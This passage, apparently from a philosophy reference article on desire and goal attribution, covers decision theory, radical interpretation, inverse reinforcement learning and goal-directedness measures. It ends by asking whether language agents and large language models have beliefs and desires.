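| Coffee and sleep | 8 | 2 |
| Sleep without coffee | 5 | 2 |
| Coffee without sleep | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

From these numbers, we would expect decaffeinated coffee to tempt Marta but not Leo. Marta also has something to regret, because she would have preferred an outcome that was not available.

Marta's utilities of 8, 5, 3 and 0 do not show how much the conflict matters to her. Suppose that Nadia cares ten times as much as Marta does about everything, so that her utilities are 80, 50, 30 and 0. In standard decision theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change her choices, including her choices between gambles. Marta and Nadia therefore have the same preferences, although Marta gives up her coffee easily and Nadia is in anguish. A decision theorist may say that "ten times as much" means nothing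 here, since no choice could reveal it. Anyone who thinks that desires are only dispositions to act has to agree. On the wider account, which also counts dispositions to feel, the two women do differ, because Nadia is disposed to feel far more than Marta does.

The ranking also does not show why Marta ranks the outcomes as she does. She might prefer sleep to coffee because she is tired, or because she promised her doctor to rest. The two reasons would lead to different behaviour if the doctor released her from the promise. A decision theorist can add promises and whatever else matters to the description of the outcomes, but must first know what Marta cares about.

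### Drinking it anyway

Suppose Marta decides that it would be best to refuse the coffee, then smells it and drinks it. She may say between sips that she is making a mistake, and mean it. Philosophers call it weakness of will when someone acts against her own judgement of what would be best. If her preferences are just whatever ranking fits her choices, she preferred the coffee at that moment, and it looks as though she changed her mind, even if she still thinks she should refuse it.

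What happened is easier to describe if each desire has its own disposition. How strongly Marta is disposed to act on a desire need not match how important she thinks it is. The smell may briefly raise the strength of her desire for coffee from 3 to 6 without changing her view that sleep matters more. Her wish to sleep, which has a strength of 5, then no longer masks her disposition to drink. A holist can say that the smell changed her overall disposition but not her judgement. That leaves out that her wish to sleep is as strong as before.

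Self-control is more puzzling, because it seems that Marta can resist the coffee she most wants to drink only if she also most wants to resist it, and she cannot most want both. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith suggest that self-control need not be an action. Marta may be disposed to have certain thoughts at the right moment, such as picturing herself awake at three in the morning, and these may weaken her desire for the coffee. Her wish to sleep could manifest in such a thought even when the wish is too weak to make her refuse. But people also seem to control themselves deliberately, as Marta would if she pushed the cup away, and a thought that just happens to come to her does not explain that.

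## How far can conduct settle which goals an agent has?

In the tables about Marta and Leo, we began with the strengths of their desires and worked out what they would choose. Observers of real people have to work backward, from choices to desires. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. It is often harder than the forward problem, because different causes can have the same effect.

### Two reasons to carry an umbrella

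Suppose that, on a single scale, Asha's dislike of carrying an umbrella is 2 and her dislike of getting soaked is 10. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, so her expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 0.3 × 10 = 3. That is more than 2, so she takes it. Tom dislikes carrying an umbrella as much as Asha does. He thinks the probability of rain is only 0.1, but he has a weak chest, and his dislike of getting soaked is 30. His expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so he takes his umbrella too.

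Offering them heavier umbrellas doesn't help, since each will carry an umbrella only if the burden of carrying it is at most 3. A 0.5 probability of rain and a harm of 6 from getting wet would also fit this conduct. Again, we can't infer what an agent believes from its conduct without assuming what it wants, or infer what it wants without assuming what it believes.

Other choices do separate Asha from Tom. The table gives the most that each would pay in three cases:

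| What is on offer | Asha | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| An umbrella today | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| An umbrella after a trusted forecast puts rain at 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| A ticket that pays 10 if it rains | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

The forecast gives them the same belief, so any remaining difference comes from how much they mind a soaking. The ticket pays out on rain whether or not anyone gets wet, so it shows how likely they think rain is. But each test relies on an assumption about their minds. The forecast works only if both of them believe it, and the ticket only if money matters to them as much on wet days as on dry ones. If Tom cares three times as much about money when it rains, because he will need a taxi, the ticket is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 to him, and his choices look like Asha's again.

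### What the representation theorems establish

Frank Ramsey found a way into the circle in *Truth and Probability*, an essay he wrote in 1926. Suppose Asha prefers cake to an apple and doesn't care for its own sake how a certain coin lands. Ramsey would offer her a choice between cake on heads with an apple on tails, and an apple on heads with cake on tails. If she has no preference between these gambles, then, where *p* is her probability for heads and *u* measures how much she likes each prize,

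*p·u(cake) + (1 − p)·u(apple) = p·u(apple) + (1 − p)·u(cake)*

This simplifies to (2p − 1)(u(cake) − u(apple)) = 0. She prefers cake, so the second bracket is not zero, and *p* must be 1/2. We have learned one of her beliefs without knowing how much she likes cake.

We can now use the coin to measure desires. Asha will put up with a burden of up to 5 to avoid a coin toss that would soak her on heads, and Tom will put up with one of up to 15 to avoid the same risk. A soaking is therefore as bad as a burden of 10 for her and 30 for him. Since each will carry an umbrella if the burden is no more than 3, her probability for rain must be 0.3 and his must be 0.1.

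Leonard Savage proved a more general result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). For Savage, an act is anything that yields an outcome for each way the world might be. If a person's preferences among acts obey his axioms, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and one utility function *u* apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act *f* with the greater expected utility:

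*EU(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s))*

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world. Results of this kind, called representation theorems, show that preferences alone can determine both beliefs and desires, but only for people who satisfy demanding conditions.

One axiom requires a person to rank every pair of acts, including acts that nobody could perform. Another requires her, when comparing two acts, to ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Many people violate the second axiom in a problem devised by Maurice Allais. They prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11·u(£1m) is greater than 0.10·u(£5m)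 and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

Even for someone who obeys all the axioms, *P* is unique only if outcomes have the same utility in every state. Suppose Tom gives rain a probability of 0.1, but everything matters three times as much to him as to Asha on wet days, and seven-ninths as much on dry days. Since 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7, he will rank every act exactly as she does, so no choice could reveal that his beliefs differ from hers. Savage's formula excludes this case by assuming that *u* does not depend on the weather.

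The theorems also describe the person as maximising expected utility. They don't show that she calculates anything, which suits dispositionalists, because they can treat the probabilities and utilities as a summary of what she is disposed to choose. But the theorems don't rule out describing the same choices as those of someone who does not maximise at all.

### Choosing an interpretation

If Asha tells us how likely she thinks rain is, we still have to work out what her words mean, because speech is conduct too. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a friend watches a ketch sail by and remarks on the handsome yawl. He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use "yawl" as other people use "ketch". Davidson's *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) therefore treats interpretation as working out beliefs and meanings together, much as a decision theorist works out probabilities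 and utilities together.

Davidson's solution was a principle of charity. An interpreter must assume that the speaker is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true, at least as the interpreter sees it. If the friend has a clear view of the boat and knows about sailing, the charitable conclusion is that he uses the word oddly. Davidson thought that without this assumption, interpreters could not begin to identify beliefs or meanings.

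In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) set himself a similar task with a man called Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could find out so much about Karl. Lewis's version of the principle of charity requires us to give Karl the beliefs and desires we would have had with his evidence and training. His rationalisation principle requires those beliefs and desires to make sense of what Karl does.

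Lewis's principle of charity allows for more error than a principle that simply required Karl to agree with us. If Karl has read only a newspaper that forecast sunshine, we should expect him to be wrong about the rain, because we would have been wrong too. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is a member of a kind. We can identify a state of Karl's partly by what it typically does in others like him, even if it does something unusual in him.

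Daniel Dennett judged attributions of beliefs and desires by how well they predict conduct. He described taking the "intentional stance" towards something as treating it as a rational agent, attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. This is usually the only practical way to predict a chess program's next move, but it adds nothing to physics when predicting how a stone will fall. Dennett held that anything whose conduct can be predicted reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires.

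To explain how such beliefs could be real, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compared them to patterns in a noisy picture. He made six grids of 900 black or white dots by adding between 1 and 50 per cent noise to the same row of squares. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, we can describe the grid by describing the squares and listing nine exceptions. Locating each exception takes ten binary digits, so the list takes about 90, compared with 900 to record the whole picture dot by dot. With 50 per cent noise, no description is shorter than the dot-by-dot record. Dennett thought that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than that record, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. "Ines wants a beer" similarly describes a great deal about Ines in a few words, with some exceptions.

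Suppose Asha and Tom have both read a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain. Davidson, Dennett and Lewis would all first attribute a probability of 0.3 to each of them, and so infer that a soaking has a disutility of 10 for each. This is wrong about Tom, who distrusts forecasts and thinks rain less likely. Davidson would correct the attribution if Tom's other remarks and choices made better sense with a lower probability, and Dennett would correct it if a lower probability improved his predictions. Lewis could also consider how Tom came to distrust forecasts and what is going on inside him.

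Dennett, Davidson and Lewis disagree more sharply about cases where different attributions still fit equally well. Dennett allowed that two observers might see different patterns in the same person, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no deeper fact about which was right. Davidson compared the choice to one between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which record the same facts with different numbers. Both were responding to W. V. Quine, who argued that there is never a uniquely correct account of what someone means and believes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Lewis, by contrast, said that if anyone proved that two quite different accounts of Karl perfectly satisfied all the known constraints, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

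### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists face this problem when they want a machine to learn a task by watching a person perform it. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and receives a number called a reward at each step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the usual task is to find the policy that brings the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed this task by starting with optimal behaviour and asking which rewards it could be optimal for.

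Usually a great many rewards qualify. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof for rewards that depend only on the agent's state. A policy π is optimal if, in every state *s*, its action leads to a future at least as good as any other action *a* would:

*Σ P(s′ | s, π(s))·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)*

Here *V(s′)* is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state *s′* onwards, with later rewards counting for less. If the reward is zero everywhere, then *V* is zero everywhere, and the condition holds for any policy, because no choice is worse than another for an agent that cares about nothing. So a woman who drives carefully to work every morning could meet the condition even if she were indifferent to where she ends up.

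Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward on which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives, and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they penalised rewards with many non-zero values. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge with the observed actions to give each possible reward a probability, rather than choosing one. Both methods exclude the woman with no preferences only because someone has decided beforehand what sort of reward is plausible.

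We can learn more from people who are a little erratic. Suppose Rosa picks the better of two drinks more often the bigger the difference between them, according to the rule

*log(probability of tea / probability of coffee) = Q(tea) − Q(coffee)*

where *Q* is the value of each choice, including what it leads to. If she picks tea 80 per cent of the time, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. An agent with zero reward everywhere would pick each drink half the time, so that explanation fails. Rosa's mistakes show how much she prefers tea, which perfect consistency would have hidden.

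Some ambiguity remains even so. Suppose Priya walks to work over a bridge and gets a reward of 10 for arriving. On a rival account, she also gets 4 for each step that takes her onto the bridge and loses 4 for each step that takes her off it. Whatever route she follows, the extra amounts cancel out, so the two accounts predict the same walk. In general, if later rewards count for β times as much at each step, one can choose any function Φ of the states and replace the reward *r* with

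*r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)*

without changing the agent's policy. *E* stands for the average over the states that the action might lead to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, for agents who choose by Rosa's rule in a fixed environment, rewards are recoverable only up to a change of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions.

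This ambiguity matters only when the environment changes. Suppose a flood carries the bridge away, and stepping through the gate leaves Priya on the bank. If the 4 came from stepping through the gate, she would step through it again and again. If she only wanted to reach work, she would look for another way across. Observers who see how optimal agents behave in enough different environments can resolve the ambiguity, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

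But they must know what the agent believes about each environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's rewards, its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. If the rewards are known, as they are not in the umbrella example, beliefs become easier to recover. A server in tennis presumably wants to win the game, so economists can assign 1 to winning and 0 to losing and use his serves to estimate what he expects each kind of serve to achieve.

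Observers can also predict some of what an agent will do without knowing exactly which goals it has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the models of the world that an agent might have, given its past actions, and examines which actions those models allow in new circumstances. Similarly, we can predict that Asha and Tom will both take an umbrella today, but we don't know how much either would pay after a worse forecast.

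### Tea, coffee and unknown rationality

These methods assume that people pursue their goals well, or at least that their mistakes follow a known rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward *R* paired with a planner *p*. The planner turns rewards into policies, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's complete policy.

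Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Person | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser who likes tea | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest reward |
| Minimiser who likes coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the rewards are |

Further tests would not separate the three planners, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers every circumstance and all three have to match it. If someone swapped the cups, an ordinary creature of habit might reach to the left as usual and end up with coffee. But if the maximiser would notice the swap, or cross the road to a café that still had tea, so would the minimiser and the creature of habit in the argument. The minimiser works out with great skill how to get the drink she likes least.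 The creature of habit has an enormous set of habits, including crossing the road when there is no tea on this side.

For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to a helper who knows everything a person would do but nothing about how rational she is. Whatever the helper does, some reward compatible with all the evidence would leave it short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible helper.

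The minimiser and the creature of habit sound like needlessly complicated inventions, so the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument against simplicity has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can easily work out the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
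2. All three kinds of pair in the table can be made from the policy with a few extra lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as any pair could be.
3. A realistic account of a human being has to specify her biases as well as her goals, and will be longer.

The simple maximiser seems quite sensible in the case of tea, but not for a whole human life, because her reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. On this account, the stutterer wants to stutter and the tennis player wants his double fault. A sensible account would describe these as failures, and do so in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe these people's desires, one would have to work out how much of each offer for chocolate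 came from wanting it.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account from its exact opposite, because negating both the reward and the planner leaves the policy the same and adds only a few symbols to the program. This is the strongest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Their claim that realistic accounts are longer is weaker, and they offer it as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true account of a person was a single character. They can reply only that no reasonable language is like that, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

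None of this shows that people cannot understand one another. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, and conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions. Davidson and Lewis had already proposed some such assumptions under the name of charity. Lewis would presumably have taken the minimiser as proof that charity is part of what makes Karl's desires what they are, since hardly anyone would want coffee and work tirelessly to avoid it.

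Quite modest assumptions may be enough to infer people's goals despite particular biases. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman considered people who walk through a town in search of lunch. One man sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, perhaps giving way to temptation. Another takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, perhaps because he knows he would give way. A program that allows for temptation can infer from such routes that both prefer the café on reflection, while one that assumes perfect rationality would infer that the first man simply wanted doughnuts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption that the person observed performs optimally, and its method returns a set of feasible rewards. Such methods narrow the range of answers by assuming limits on how irrational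 a person can be. They don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose result applies when no such limits are assumed.

Another response is to look inside the agent. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may call because she wants his money and thinks her hand is better, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. This works only if we know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

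A dispositionalist can also question whether the table describes three different people. On the refined action-based definition, the minimiser wants tea, because she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get it. The −1 in her row is only an odd way of recording this. The creature of habit also wants tea if her habits adapt to every obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is still correct, but on this view the "reward" in two of their descriptions is not a desire.

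### Is there a goal there at all?

It may also be unclear whether a thing has a goal at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. In the paper's terms, we describe a device by how it responds to its inputs and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees".

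Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two hypotheses: that the triangle was an agent whose goal was to reach one of the balloons, and that it was a device that responded only to its last move and the square in front of it. They gave the hypotheses equal odds at the start, worked out how probable the triangle's path was on each, and applied Bayes' rule. When the triangle ran in circles, the device hypothesis came out far more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was favoured by about 940 to 1. The agent hypothesis was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because even an indirect route there was hard to explain as a series of reactions.

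The results depend on which goals the observer considers. The observer classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but staying near walls was not among the goals it considered. It also gave a triangle that moved at random a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither of the two possible descriptions fit that triangle well.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method looks only at what a thing actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way.

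In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter swaps the probabilities for the cheese, left becomes the better direction. If the mouse switches to left after having time to learn this, that is evidence it was heading right because of the cheese. If it keeps going right, the cheese was probably not its reason.

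This is close to the dispositional idea that having a goal involves varying one's means as circumstances vary. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat would still switch the cooler on when it was cold, so by this standard the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues say the same of many programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to what actions achieve but the finished program generally doesn't without further training. This may be too strict, since a program that has learned to handle several kinds of ice might adapt without more training.

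Neither method gives a degree of goal-directedness that one could compare across different levels of skill. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that does. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that the agent is good at pursuing the goal, they consider every level of success it could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it on average and is otherwise as random as possible. If *U* is a utility function that represents the goal, call the set of these policies M(U). The goal-directedness of a policy π towards *U* is then

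*MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log m(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ]*

The maximum is over all the policies *m* in M(U). *D* is a decision, *n* is the number of options it offers, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions. *E* is the average over what an agent following π would do. The name stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is a measure of randomness.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The policy in M(U) that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average score for its predictions is

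*0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50*

A random guess between two options scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because such consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this result can make the second mouse's score negative. This seems right if the question is what the mouse wants, and it means deciding not to count the mouse as one that likes cheese but tries to get as little of it as possible.

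The measure also depends on what the observer thinks the goal might be about. Any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score if we let its goal be to perform the actions it performs. If we leave out what it cares about, its score may be misleadingly low. Easy goals also score lower than hard ones. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as success from one square to four, and the score of a perfect policy fell because more ways of behaving would have succeeded by luck. The measure describes an agent only in the circumstances in which it has been tested. Two agents with nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference sends them to different places.

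A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. A badger that cannot climb a fence may want the peanuts behind it as much as one that can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI systems and so tests what they can do before assessing which goals they pursue.

Some researchers doubt that such measures could ever be objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that they could not, because both behavioural methods and methods that look inside a system rest on assumptions about what a goal is. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It also questions whether agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents in the way measures such as Orseau's require.

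These doubts don't show that any attribution is as good as any other. Whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves doesn't depend on the observer's opinion. But the observer does choose which changes to try and which outcomes to treat as possible goals. Examining the agent's internal states might restrict the choice further. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets out conditions for interpreting a system's internal states as beliefs. The states must change in response to evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and the system must act optimally given those beliefs and its goal. But an observer has to propose the beliefs and the goal before checking whether the system fits them.

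### What is left over

Suppose an observer knew everything the tea drinker would do in any circumstances. A reductive dispositionalist who defines desires by behaviour would say there was nothing more to find out. On this view, the maximiser, the minimiser and the creature of habit are one person described in three ways, just as Asha is the same agent as the Tom to whom everything matters more on wet days. Choosing between these descriptions is like choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade, and it would be a mistake to look for the true one.

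A reductionist of Lewis's kind can look beyond conduct, because his definitions refer to inner states and their causes. On his view, Alice's inner states can settle whether she wants Bob's money or his affection, even if she would make the same bets either way. But he must show that those states fit one account better than the other, and for some agents they may fit both equally well.

For a non-reductive dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel, thoughts and feelings may settle which goals an agent has. The minimiser might love the smell of coffee, daydream about it, and feel a pang each time she reaches for the tea, while the creature of habit might feel nothing about either drink. Both would then differ from someone who enjoys tea, although Schwitzgebel might say that the minimiser only "kind of" wants coffee, since she has the feelings that go with wanting it but always acts against them.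 Feelings could also distinguish Asha from Tom. If it rains, Tom should be more surprised than she is, because he thought it less likely.

But an observer may be unable to tell from conduct which goal an agent has. A complete policy includes everything a person would say, so if the minimiser has the same policy as the tea lover, she will also say that she loves tea and has never cared for coffee. She is like Putnam's X-worlders, who hide their pain perfectly. With humans, we can use what we know about brains like our own, and hardly anyone pretends so thoroughly. With a creature built very differently from us, the non-reductive dispositionalist may have to say that there is a fact about what it wants, but that nobody knows how to discover it.

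## Do AI systems have beliefs and desires on these accounts?

People often describe a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude as thinking or wanting things. The program behind a chatbot is a large language model. Its makers first train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then fine-tune it, usually by having people or other programs rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. To reply to a user, the model predicts the next piece of text, adds it to the conversation, and repeats.

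This description does not mention beliefs or desires, but neither does a description of neurons. A dispositionalist asks what the system would do, and perhaps feel, in a wide range of circumstances. Whether she concludes that it has beliefs and desires depends on which dispositions she counts as relevant and what she takes "the system" to be.

### The Valentine's party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing programs have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. Their main examples are language agents, programs that use a large language model to plan and to act, usually with a stored memory. In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated village called Smallville whose residents are language agents. Each agent has a backstory, written in English, that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The agent records what it observes in a file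 called its memory stream. The language model picks out the memories that matter most, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that the agent met every resident of Smallville, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

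Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "narrow dispositionalism" for any dispositional account that leaves out feelings. Such an account can include dispositions to enter other mental states, such as forming a plan, so it need not be behaviourist. Stalnaker's definitions are one example. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent wants a party in Stalnaker's sense, because its invitations and enquiries are part of a disposition to bring one about. They add that little else would unite its many conversations that day.

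Other theories lead to the same conclusion for different reasons. The sentences in the agent's memory have content and help to cause what it does, which is roughly what Fodor required of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agent's language of thought is English. On Lewis's functionalism, the agent also seems to have beliefs and desires, because its designers built it to work the way common-sense psychology describes. A functionalist who defines belief by the scientific details of human cognition may disagree.

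For a dispositionalist, the sentence about the party is at most the categorical basis of the desire. Whether the agent wants a party depends on how it would behave if things went differently. Suppose someone closed the café where the party was to take place. Looking for another room would be evidence that the agent wanted a party, while recording the closure in its memory but still sending people to the locked café would be evidence against it. One successful party doesn't show which it would do, because a program with a fixed list of visits and questions could have had the same conversations. If someone rewrote the backstory to describe the agent as hating parties, and it still organised this one as resourcefully as before, a narrow dispositionalist would say that it still wanted the party.

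Stalnaker's definition is very permissive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, under it, even a simple program trained by reinforcement learning could have beliefs if its responses to changes around it helped it achieve its goals. Some philosophers will see this as a reason to reject the definition.

### Wanting without feeling

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "wide dispositionalism" for accounts on which the dispositions that make up beliefs and desires include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Two examples are Schwitzgebel's liberal dispositionalism and the view that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. If the party planner feels nothing, it wants nothing on the pleasure-based view, and it is at best a borderline case on Schwitzgebel's view.

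Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for leaving feelings out. First, they think someone could desire to do her duty and act on that desire without feeling any pleasure. Second, if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious.

The first reason is weak, because Schwitzgebel doesn't say that every desire involves pleasure. Carla took no pleasure in going to the parents' meeting, but she would presumably have felt guilty if she had missed it. The example of the aliens is better, but people may be quick to say that aliens want things because they assume that they feel something, and might hesitate if they learned otherwise.

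Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from finding it genuinely appealing, and he thinks that only getting what we find appealing makes our lives go better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss this distinction and suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning from its basic goals, rather than from habit or something like addiction. But Quinn's radio man could reason very well about sockets and extension leads without finding anything appealing in a radio that is on, so reasoning from a goal does not seem to be what makes the goal attractive.

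### A board inside the model

The designers of Smallville wrote the agents' goals in English. A language model on its own has no such written goals, so it is harder to say whether anything in it could be a belief or a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, approach the question by asking whether language models have inner states that represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

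Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions:

1. The state carries information about the world.
2. It helps to cause what the system does.
3. It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning.
4. Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
5. It arose through a process of selection, as eyes did.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no description of the rules or the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

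The probe could have recovered the board even if Othello-GPT made no use of the information, since the probe might have learned the rules and reconstructed the board from the moves. The researchers therefore altered the model's inner activity to correspond to a different position, and its predictions changed as they would if it were using a representation of the board. The model had not just memorised games either. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers trained the model only on games that began with three of them, it did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

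Goldstein and Levinstein use such findings to answer three objections. One comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistical patterns in text without understanding it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a system trained to predict words may do better if it represents what the words are about. For example, some grasp of physics would help it predict the next word in a physics textbook. Othello-GPT suggests that this happens, at least in a small domain.

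The second objection is that text alone cannot connect a model to the world. Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two islands. They think that when an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus will have no idea what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure about the octopus, but they point out that it might form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, much as scientists do about things they cannot see. Many newer models also take in images as well as text. The third objection is that models only memorise text. Othello-GPT's success with unfamiliar openings counts against this.

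The evidence is mixed. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT works out its moves with thousands of separate rules of thumb. Others have found models that learned that A is B but failed when asked about B. We would hesitate to say that a person who did this believed that A was B.

### Actions in text

Goldstein and Levinstein's second test concerns action. Most chatbots have no bodies, but a person who could act only by sending messages might still want many things. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss experiments in which models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. One version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after playing the other role. This shows that its experience in the game affected its conduct, but it doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve.

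Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests, and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes certain things about the code and wants to meet the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications:

- A user gives the agent its goal.
- The agent keeps no memory from one session to the next.
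- Its training seems to produce a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt, not a settled set of values.

The first two complications should not trouble a dispositionalist much. A waiter gets many of his goals from customers, and a desire that lasts two minutes can still be a desire. Some AI agents, such as those in Smallville, also keep their memories. The third complication, instability, is more serious. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is potentially the biggest threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour.

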